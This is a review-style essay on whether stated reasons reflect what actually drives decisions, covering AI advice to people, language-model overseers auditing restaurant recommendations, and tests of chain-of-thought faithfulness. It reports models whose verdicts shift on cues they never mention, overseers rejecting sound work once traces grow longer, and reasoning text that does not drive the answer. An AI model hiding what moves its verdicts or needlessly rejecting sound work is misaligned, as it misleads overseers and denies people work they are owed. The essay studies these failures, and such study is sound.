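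Another experiment on moral dilemmas found that answers did have more influence when they came with reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia answer 18 dilemmas, 12 of which came with answers that went against common moral views. One group heard these answers from what seemed to be an AI but was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Another heard the same kind of answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A third group heard them from six other people on a video call, who were all working for the researchers.

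The researchers measured conformity with a distance score, where lower means more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, 1.23 with the AI that also gave reasons, and 1.12 with a unanimous human majority. Adding reasons closed most of the gap between the AI's influence and the human majority's.

Venerina and colleagues say their score measures distance from answers derived from a control group, who decided without any influence. Taken literally, a low score would then mean that people had resisted the AI. The researchers interpret low scores the opposite way, and their description doesn't resolve the conflict.

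If their reading is correct, the two experiments' results may differ because the advice did. Participants in the bridge experiment read one recommendation that many people would find defensible, while those in Russia heard a series of answers that most of them would have rejected. People may need a reason more for a strange answer than for a familiar one. The researchers also interviewed 60 participants about how they had reached their decisions, so they had both decisions and reasons, with and without an AI's justification. But they used the interviews only as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically.

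### Why ratings are not reasons

Many of these experiments measured trust, confidence or usefulness instead of reasons, probably because participants can fill in a rating scale in a second. A trust rating measures what someone thinks of the AI, and a confidence rating measures how sure she is of her own answer, but neither records her reason for that answer.

A person's decision, stated reason and confidence can each change without the others. Suppose a loan reviewer rejects an applicant for missed payments and rates her confidence at 5 out of 7. She then reads that the AI also recommends rejection because of the missed payments, and she raises her confidence to 7, but her reason stays the same. If the AI had pointed to the applicant's low income instead, she might have written "low income" on the form and left her confidence at 5. A researcher who recorded only confidence would see a change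 in the first case but miss the change of reason in the second.

People's ratings of an AI don't reliably follow their decisions either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. With these tailored arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and they tended to move towards the AI's ranking. Yet people who received tailored arguments did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

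In the bridge experiment, arguments raised the ratings but didn't change the judgments. With the stocks, tailored arguments changed the rankings while most of the ratings stayed the same. Ratings therefore can't substitute for measurements of judgments or rankings, or vice versa.

In two further experiments, people's ratings and decisions did not change together. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterward, the odds that an AI would persuade them to pay money or choose a particular hotel were 42% lower than for people who had watched a video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so trust can't easily explain the difference in decisions. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed 204 people a language model's rationale as either text or a diagram.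 For verbal problems, diagrams helped people judge when to trust the AI, but people found them more tiring and less satisfying than text. For visual problems, people found the diagrams more engaging but judged the AI less well with them.

These results make it plausible that people underestimate how much an AI influences them, but they don't establish it. Rahman and colleagues found that the tailored arguments influenced people more, and that people felt more influenced by them. This shows that people had some awareness of the influence, but not whether they judged its size correctly.

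A direct test would compare how many people say the AI changed their decision with how many decisions it must have changed. The bridge experiment shows how to calculate the second number. Among people who received reasoned advice from a moral advisor, 75% endorsed pushing the stranger when advised to, and 18% did when advised not to. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, at least 57 in 100 would have judged differently if they had received the opposite advice. If researchers asked these people whether the opposite advice would have changed their judgment and only 20 in 100 said yes, at least 37 in 100 would be wrong about how the advice affected them.

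### What people cite and what moves them

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured which piece of information changed people's judgments and which one they mentioned, so influence can be compared with stated reasons. The experiment showed people what a crowd had thought, without the crowd's arguments, and did not involve an AI's explanation.

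The researchers took 135 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where users decide whether the person telling the story is in the wrong. Each of the 2,159 participants judged two disputes and said how confident they were. Some then saw how many Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, which the researchers call controversy. Some saw how certain the users on each side had sounded. Others saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged the dispute again and could explain in writing why they had or hadn't changed their answer.

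A judgment counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. It counted as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident, so people who started at the top of the confidence scale could not strengthen their judgment.

| What people saw | Weakened | Strengthened, where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
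| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

In their written explanations, people mentioned controversy most often, and they mentioned the certainty of users who agreed with them more often than that of users who disagreed. This order fits the changes in their judgments. Compared with the control group, the share of judgments that weakened was 10.6 percentage points higher when people saw only controversy and 5.3 points higher when they saw only certainty. When people saw both signals, their judgments weakened less if the users who agreed with them sounded certain, but the certainty of users who disagreed no longer had a clear effect.

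The order fits less well for strengthened judgments. The two signals had almost identical effects on these when shown alone, even though people were more likely to mention controversy. "Weakened" also includes people who kept their verdict but felt less sure of it, so these percentages are not rates of changed decisions.

Even the good match is only between averages. Nisbett and Wilson would point out that a stranger could probably have guessed it, since most people would expect a divided crowd to be more unsettling than a confident one. People can also mention a signal without claiming that it influenced them. Someone who writes "most people disagree with me, but they're wrong" mentions controversy but denies that it swayed her. Because the explanations were optional, people who had thought about the signals may also have been more likely to write one.

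The disputes varied widely in how divided the crowd was, which makes a stricter test possible. If the written reasons are accurate, the judgments of people who cite controversy should depend more on the size of the opposing crowd than those of people who don't. Researchers could run the same test on loan reviewers who have read an AI's explanation, by varying applicants' incomes and checking whether reviewers who write "low income" respond to income more than the others do.

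## Language models that check other models' work

Unlike people, language models can write down a reason for every decision with almost no added time or expense. Organisations increasingly use one model as an *overseer*, which accepts or rejects another model's work and gives a reason. Chen and colleagues collected thousands of these verdicts with their stated reasons.

### Auditing a restaurant recommendation

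The overseers audited an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one, a customer wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food and service, on a budget. The overseer saw four restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from real customer reviews, and the assistant's recommendation. In the sound version, the assistant recommended Le Sel, which met every requirement. In the flawed version, it recommended Chateau West, which was too expensive. Every flawed recommendation violated exactly one requirement, and the overseer could always see the evidence on the screen.

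Chen and colleagues paired each recommendation with one of four traces:

- no trace at all
- a four-step summary
- a walkthrough with a separate step for each requirement
- the same walkthrough plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement, which in flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed

They also showed the reviews with or without evidence labels. Without labels, an overseer could read a complaint about an $80 meal but not tell which restaurant had served it. (The price tiers still gave Chateau West away.)

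The five overseers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. They were warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told to check its claims against the evidence. Each judged every combination three times. Nine of the 4,560 replies were unusable, leaving 4,551 judgments.

### Seeing faults and suspecting them

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more recommendations overall. Signal detection theory separates the two. Here, a *hit* is the rejection of a flawed recommendation, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a sound one. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones, and the *decision criterion* (c) measures how readily it rejects them.

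The theory assumes that each recommendation looks wrong to some degree, and that the overseer rejects whatever looks wrong enough. The degrees form two bell curves, one for sound work and one, further along, for flawed work. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

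d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A more negative c means the checker rejects more readily.

A hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite. The usual correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) writes out, adds half a rejection to the count and one judgment to the total. With no trace and no labels, the overseers rejected 98.6% of flawed recommendations and 39% of sound ones. The correction lowers the first figure to 98.4% and barely changes the second, so

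d′ = 2.15 − (−0.28) = 2.43

c = −½ (2.15 − 0.28) ≈ −0.94.

Chen and colleagues, working from unrounded rates, report 2.42 and −0.94. The table gives their results for all five overseers together, without labels.

| Trace | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
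| Walkthrough with extra claim | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

In this experiment, the overseers caught nearly every error whatever the trace, but detailed traces led them to reject more sound work. Many people worry about the opposite mistake, that a thorough-looking trace will lead an overseer to pass bad work. Across judgments with and without labels, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.63). Length alone doesn't explain this, because the last trace, the longest, caused no more false alarms than the plain walkthrough.

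Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the criterion but not sensitivity. The finding about sensitivity is less certain than it appears from the table, because the overseers missed so few errors. With the walkthrough, they caught all of about 285 flawed recommendations. If they had missed one, d′ would have been about 2.31 instead of 2.66. The errors were also easy to find, so the experiment can't show whether a trace would help to hide a subtle one.

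The harm from the extra suspicion depends on what the work is for. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the walkthrough would prevent 7 missed errors and cause 105 more false alarms. It would be worth showing only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Five different overseers

The models differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Three of them raised false alarms much more often as the trace grew, with or without labels. The table shows their false-alarm rates with no trace and with the longest one.

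| Overseer | No labels, no trace | No labels, longest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The claim that only the criterion moved is wrong for Qwen3. The published figures imply that its sensitivity without labels also fell, from about 2.2 to 0.7. It was already rejecting every flawed recommendation, so its hit rate could not rise as its false-alarm rate approached 100% and it came to reject nearly all the sound recommendations too.

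Without labels, the false-alarm rates of the two Claude models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues describe both models as robust. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in Gemma 3. The evidence of robustness is better with labels, especially for Opus 4.7, whose false-alarm rate did not rise with the trace. The experiment can't show why the models differ, because their size, developer and training all vary.

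Confidence ratings would have identified some of the false alarms. Gemma 3's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3, which raised the most false alarms, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9.

### Removing a reason for rejection

Labels reduced false alarms from 592 to 342, each out of about 1,140 judgments of sound recommendations, so the rate fell from 52% to 30%. Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons for all 934 false alarms into four categories. The table shows approximate counts calculated from their published percentages. Because of rounding, the first column adds up to slightly more than its total.

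| Stated reason for rejecting sound work | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell which restaurant a review describes | 355 | 0 |
| No review confirms that a requirement is met | 65 | 164 |
| A review counts against the restaurant | 172 | 164 |
| Other | 6 | 14 |
| All false alarms | 592 | 342 |

Most of the false alarms remained even though the most common reason for them, "cannot tell," disappeared. If every "cannot tell" rejection had become an approval and nothing else had changed, there would have been 237 false alarms. There were 342, or 105 more. In the same comparison, rejections for lack of positive proof rose by about 99. So the labels changed decisions, but less than they changed the reasons.

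With labels showing which restaurant each review described, the overseers raised 250 fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that many of the earlier false alarms happened because the overseers couldn't match reviews to restaurants. If they had rejected the work for some other reason, the labels would have changed the reasons they gave but not their verdicts. The disappearance of the "cannot tell" reason is less informative, because an overseer was unlikely to give that reason once the label named the restaurant.

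The 105 could have arisen in two ways. Some recommendations may have been open to a second objection all along, like the loan applicant with both a low income and missed payments, which the overseer mentioned only once the first was gone. Or the labels may have led to some new rejections, for example by showing that none of the reviews about service described the recommended restaurant.

The explanation shown in this experiment is the trace, and the labels make its effect on the models' reasons easiest to see. Qwen3's rejections for lack of positive proof rose from 3 with no trace to 15 with the longest one, and MiniMax's rose from 11 to 22. Those increases account for about half of Qwen3's additional false alarms and perhaps two-thirds of MiniMax's. A trace in which everything was said to be checked apparently led these models to require proof of everything, and their verdicts changed along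 with their stated reasons.

### The same recommendation, rejected for a new reason

The table's totals don't establish that the overseers rejected about a hundred recommendations first for one reason and then for another. Since 592 and 342 add up to less than 1,140, the two sets of false alarms need not overlap at all.

For Qwen3 with the longest trace, they must. It rejected 96% of sound recommendations without labels and 65% with them, so by the arithmetic of the foreman experiment, at least

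96 + 65 − 100 = 61%

of its judgments were rejections both ways. Chen and colleagues don't break the reasons down by model, but suppose Qwen3 cited "cannot tell" in 60% of its false alarms without labels, like the overseers as a whole. That would be about 58% of its judgments, and at least 58 + 65 − 100 = 23% would have kept the verdict and changed the reason, because no overseer gave that reason once the labels were there. This is a guess about one model in its most suspicious condition, but it suggests that the pattern is probably in the data.

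The experiment's data could answer this question, because every overseer judged every recommendation with and without labels. Someone would have to pair those judgments and compare the reasons wherever the overseer rejected the recommendation both times. They would also need to account for verdict changes unrelated to the labels. MiniMax gave inconsistent verdicts on 16.8% of the prompts it received three times in identical form, compared with about 1% for the Claude models.

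In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge which of two summaries was better. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries. The judges first saw the summaries with no information about their source, then with a note saying that a language model had written one and older software the other. This note could be false. Tapwal and colleagues compared the judges' explanations only where the verdict stayed the same.

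On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), the explanations differed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. Scores that high are hard to believe. The formula treats each explanation as a direction in space, so the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions, though both were short comments on the same summaries. As a second measure, the researchers checked whether the wording of an explanation fitted the note. It did in roughly 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25 to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but in 10% or fewer for the other three models. The researchers give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that the results may depend on the scoring method. The design is the right one, but these results are weak evidence that reasons changed while verdicts stayed the same.

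### How far to trust the overseers' reasons

The argument from the counts depends on how Chen and colleagues classified the reasons. Two language models, one of them from outside the panel of overseers, sorted all 934 reasons. Two people then sorted a sample of 103 without knowing which overseer had written each reason, whether that overseer had seen labels, or how the models had classified the reason. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 between the models, 0.87 between the people, and 0.71 to 0.76 between people and models.

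People agreed with the models most often on the crucial category, "cannot tell", confirming all 17 of one model's uses of it in the sample and 18 of the other's 19. The boundary between "no proof" and "evidence against" is probably less clear. Still, the second model's percentages imply an even larger rise in rejections for lack of proof, from about 59 to 178.

Such agreement shows that the researchers read the reasons correctly, but not that the reasons were true. Chen and colleagues caution that the reasons are still self-reports. Some rejections that cited evidence against a restaurant may also have been defensible, since a restaurant can meet a requirement overall and still have a customer who complains that it doesn't.

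The researchers chose the fault in each flawed recommendation, so they knew the right reason for rejecting it. When the overseers caught a flawed recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98.1% of the time, so they were not catching errors by accident. But naming the fault doesn't prove that it caused the rejection. With the longest trace and no labels, Qwen3 rejected 96% of recommendations that had no fault. It would probably have rejected most of the flawed ones even without their faults, so the reason it gave could be true of the restaurant without having caused the rejection.

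Overseers do worse at naming errors when the errors are subtle. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose the better of two answers and give a brief reason. On 245 pairs that at least one model had judged incorrectly, they checked whether the reasons given for correct verdicts identified the relevant error or point of comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons did in 83.3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in only 44.4%. A company that tracked only whether Flash chose the right answer would not find out how often its reasons failed to do this.

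An overseer's decision can also depend on something other than what it was asked to check. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) asked three models to check the reasoning in solutions to mathematical problems. Changing a number in the middle of the working had no measurable effect on how often the models accepted a solution, but changing only the final number cut acceptance by 75, 64 and 20 percentage points for the three models.

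In other experiments, models changed their verdicts because of things their stated reasons left out. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tagged pieces of creative writing as old or new. Swapping the tags shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but it never mentioned the tags. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that even judges that can run their own checks may state the right conclusion and then give the opposite verdict when a false note from an "expert" contradicts the evidence.

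### Changed verdicts behind a stable accuracy

Accuracy fell by 10 points in the restaurant audits, so anyone tracking it would have noticed a change. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* shows how verdicts can change while accuracy barely does. Its 14 judges looked at an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Some answers came with a supporting explanation. The researchers recorded only verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges' reasons changed.

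The main test used 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Without explanations, the average judge rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. With a plain explanation, these rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%, so the average judge caught about 12 fewer wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 9 fewer right ones. The net effect was about 3 more mistakes in 180 verdicts, which lowered accuracy from 58.3% by less than 2 percentage points.

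Chain-of-thought explanations and explanations written to persuade gave similar results. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the kind of explanation, but the share of wrong answers it caught fell by 8 to 10 points. Someone who judged it only by accuracy would have concluded that explanations made it a better checker.

In signal detection terms, the explanations moved the criterion towards acceptance by about 0.4 on average, with 12 of the 14 judges moving in that direction. Average sensitivity showed no clear change, though the intervals allow for a modest increase or decrease. Judges accepted even answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added.

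The restaurant traces instead pushed overseers towards rejection. Images probably don't explain the difference, because *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that reasoning also swayed weaker judges towards accepting wrong answers in text-only tasks. The content of the explanations may matter more. Those in the image experiment gave reasons for the answer, such as where each line on a chart ended, while the restaurant traces contained only a claim that someone had checked.

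One of the controls in the image experiment fits this account. When the researchers gave the judges a generic paragraph about careful examination and relevant factors, with no details about the particular image, the judges became slightly more likely to reject. Explanations taken from a different question made all 14 judges more likely to reject, and the increase was much larger. The two experiments differ in their tasks, models and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give the restaurant overseers a trace that quoted the reviews supporting each step.

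## Reasoning text that can be cut or altered without altering the answer

The restaurant overseers read ready-made traces, whereas a language model that writes its own chain of thought processes that text while answering. The text may therefore be part of how the model decides, or it may have no effect. To find out, researchers can delete or change the text and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a person's train of thought.

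### Two paths to an answer

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answers 408. The question may have affected the answer through these written steps, a route that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the mediated path. The model may also have got 408 by a direct path from the question, without using the steps. It can use both paths at once.

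Reasoning text is *necessary* if removing or corrupting it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if it settles the answer without the question. The two products are sufficient because anyone who reads them can add them to get 408, but they are unnecessary if the model would have answered 408 without them. Text can also be necessary without being sufficient, if the model needs one written result but takes everything else from the question.

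Researchers usually measure whether a model needs its reasoning text by the flip rate, the share of answers that change. If they delete the chain of thought and 8 of a model's 50 answers change, the flip rate is 16%. But models often vary their answers even when nothing is deleted, as Phi-4 did in the housing experiment. If 3 of the 50 answers change when the model repeats the task, the deletion probably accounts for only about 10 of the 16 percentage points.

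Researchers can also test steps one at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a six-step chain in which deleting either of two steps changes the answer, so the necessity of the steps is 2/6, or 33%. If the model can recover the answer from just one of the six steps when it sees no others, the sufficiency of the steps is 1/6, or 17%.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

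These tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model with 175 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from eight collections, then altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- cutting the text short and asking for the answer
- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue
- rewording the beginning and letting the model continue
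- replacing the text with rows of dots

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the right answer was 7.2%. A mistake planted in the reasoning changed 24% to 20%. The model used the changed figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The reasoning text changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra processing. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that its exact wording carries hidden useful information.

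Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model produces it after reaching its conclusion. They accept that such reasoning can be faithful but see no strong reason to expect it. Larger models did worse by their measure, as the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning less often than the 13-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. Models also changed their answers less often on easier sums.

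This measure can mislead because a model that already knows the answer will give it with or without the text. On the easiest science questions, the large model was right 96% of the time in both cases, so its answers had to match on at least 92% of questions. Weak models' answers can also match because the models tend to pick a particular answer letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other families of models and corrected for this tendency. They found that the corrected scores followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), and they doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all.

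Some of that correlation comes from the correction. Bentham and colleagues divided each model's score by how often it chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. An accurate model switches letters when the right answer moves, so its divisor is small and its score goes up. The basic objection still holds, because matching answers partly reflect whether a model could have reached its answer without reasoning.

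### Answers that researchers can predict before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared removing the chain of thought with corrupting it in five small, older models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about someone speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. For each model and subject, the researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its chain of thought with either three dots or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer.

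The table gives the range across the five models. The last column shows how well the researchers could predict the answer from the model's internal activity just before reasoning began, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Subject | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by wrong text | Prediction before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.99–1.00 |
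| Acceptable behaviour | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logic puzzles | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.69–0.88 |

Removing the reasoning text changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. Both exceptions were about sports, where removal changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of the smallest Qwen model's. Wrong reasoning text changed more answers than removal did in 19 of the 20 combinations. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B changed 3 of its 50 answers without the text and 39 with the wrong text.

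Removing the reasoning text tests whether the model can reach its answer without it, while replacing it with wrong text tests whether the model keeps its answer when what looks like its own reasoning supports a different one. A loan reviewer who remembers an application may be able to decide without her notes, but if someone swaps them for notes that describe missed payments, she may trust the notes over her memory. Trusting the false notes wouldn't show that she had needed the real ones, and being able to decide without notes wouldn't show that she had ignored them the first time.

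The removal test may understate how often answers depend on the reasoning text. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 83.2% of the logic puzzles with reasoning and 72.4% without it, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on the text. Yet removing the text changed none of the 50 answers that Cox and colleagues tested. The removal test used a different prompt, which kept worked examples that included reasoning, and Cox and colleagues think these examples probably made the test easier.

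To predict answers before the reasoning began, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over questions it went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference. They then checked whether the activity for new questions pointed toward "yes" or "no". The method worked best on subjects where reasoning added little to accuracy and worst on logic puzzles, where reasoning usually helped more.

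Being able to predict a model's answer does not prove that the model had already decided on it. Cox and colleagues think they found general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a stored answer. A model might register an iPhone in 1945 as out of place before writing anything, then write that iPhones did not exist then. Its reasoning would be post-hoc by their definition even though the reason it gave was true.

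The researchers also pushed the models' internal activity towards "yes" or "no" while the models wrote. This changed more answers than equally large pushes in random directions. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. But the push continued while the model chose its final answer, so it may have affected that choice directly rather than changing an earlier commitment. In gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length, answers were harder to predict on every subject except anachronisms, and pushing had almost no effect.

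### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models, including several commercial ones. In one experiment, they tried to make the steps matter more by requiring DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model judged whether 100 reviews were positive or negative. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

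Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them important. The share of necessary steps differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, since the same model scored 10.8% and 11.9% in two other runs without the request for justification. But a similar share of a larger number of steps can mean more necessary steps. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.7 necessary steps per review under the ordinary prompt and 2.7 with the justifications, so the longer texts may have contained more necessary steps as well as more unnecessary ones.

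The test also gave the model the review again along with the remaining steps, so the model could judge the review from scratch each time. A low score shows only that the model could do without a step, not that it did so originally.

Another problem is that some of the high scores exceed what random guessing would produce. Basu and Chakraborty report that reasoning matters far more in models that developers trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Deleting a step changed 88% of OpenAI o4-mini's verdicts on reviews, compared with 0.1% of GPT-5.4's. But there are only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would change only half of them. When o4-mini saw the review and just one of its reasoning steps, it matched its original verdict 1.6% of the time, again far from the 50% expected by chance.

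A likely explanation is that the scoring software often found no verdict in the reply and counted this as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected one such error, in which their software misread Claude Opus's answers on a news-sorting task. The correction cut the measured necessity of Claude's steps from 73% to 3.5%. The contrast between kinds of training may be real, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

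### Harder problems and edited steps

If a model relies on its reasoning text only when it can't answer directly, the text should matter more on harder problems. Jia and Mu tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They took reasoning chains that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how often they classified the model as having followed the error to a wrong answer.

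| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without interference, Gemma's accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, and it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. The kind of error also differed, since the maths edits changed numbers or operations while the others inserted false claims. Jia and Mu therefore tested false claims in the school maths, which Gemma followed 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in harder arithmetic, which it followed 64.5% of the time. Within the exam questions, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

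The figure for the puzzles is probably too high, because two people checked a sample and found that the software had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random part of that sample, they put the rates at 0% for maths, 15% for exam questions and 24% for puzzles. The order is the same, but the gaps are smaller. A model may also be more likely to go wrong on a hard problem after any disruption, whether or not it follows the planted error. However, continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted words than those that did not follow the error, which is some evidence against this explanation.

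The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a model trained to reason, followed fewer errors, and the rate at which it followed them did not rise steadily with difficulty. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found similar resilience in nine reasoning models. The researchers interrupted the models' chains of thought with wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, Wikipedia passages and other material. Most models nearly always recovered the right answer. But the researchers had kept only problems that all nine models could solve, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that answers to such problems are the least likely to change.

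To recover after a Wikipedia passage interrupted their reasoning, the models wrote between 53% and 665% more than they originally had. Interruptions were usually followed by a burst of expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, hold on", which faded within about five sentences.

Rewording the reasoning had the opposite effect, even though it kept the content. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after a rewording only about 8% did. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less than they originally had, and rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Lanham and colleagues had found no such effect, but their model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences, which left it little room to reconsider.

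If a change of tone in the reasoning text can alter an answer, the answer can depend on the text without depending on the reasons stated in it. This makes it harder to test whether those reasons are faithful by checking whether altering the text changes the answer.

### Why an answer may survive

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps. But an answer can stay the same after an edit even when the reasoning matters, because the model may have repaired the damage. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a model read a false rule about multiplying by 9, wrote that it was "not quite right", and went back to the problem. The text it wrote next helped it reach the answer. To detect such repairs, researchers can let the model continue writing after the edit in one condition and make it answer immediately in another. If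 the answer stays the same only when the model can continue, the new text probably repaired the damage.

Models can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had 12 open reasoning models continue from a flawed argument, then used another model to check whether the reasoning models had identified the flaw or had changed the conclusion without doing so. They classified 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mostly because of contradictions or unexplained changes of position. Unfaithful outputs were most common in code and maths.

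That total is hard to interpret because the published formula counts an output as faithful only if the planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. If a model openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original conclusion, its output counts as unfaithful, even though the text describes what happened. The separate record of which flaws the models identified is more useful, but such records need careful checking. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the model that classified their continuations, the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%.

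A silent correction might mean that the model never used the text, or that it noticed the error and recalculated without writing anything down. We can't tell which from the text alone. Jia, Benton and Easley instead block connections inside the model, so that the answer can draw on the question or the chain of thought but not both. This shows what the model can answer from each source alone, but not how much it uses each when both are available.

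Jia and colleagues measured how much two models needed their chain of thought by blocking it and seeing how far their answers shifted. They used cases where a model's answer had changed after a hint in the question. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they considered Qwen3 more faithful. But blocking the chain of thought shifted Qwen3's answers less, and they conclude that this measure of necessity ranked the models the wrong way round. They also argue, however, that necessity is logically independent of whether the text captures everything relevant in the question. Qwen3 could therefore have reported the hint's influence more honestly while needing its text less, in which case the measure was right about necessity.

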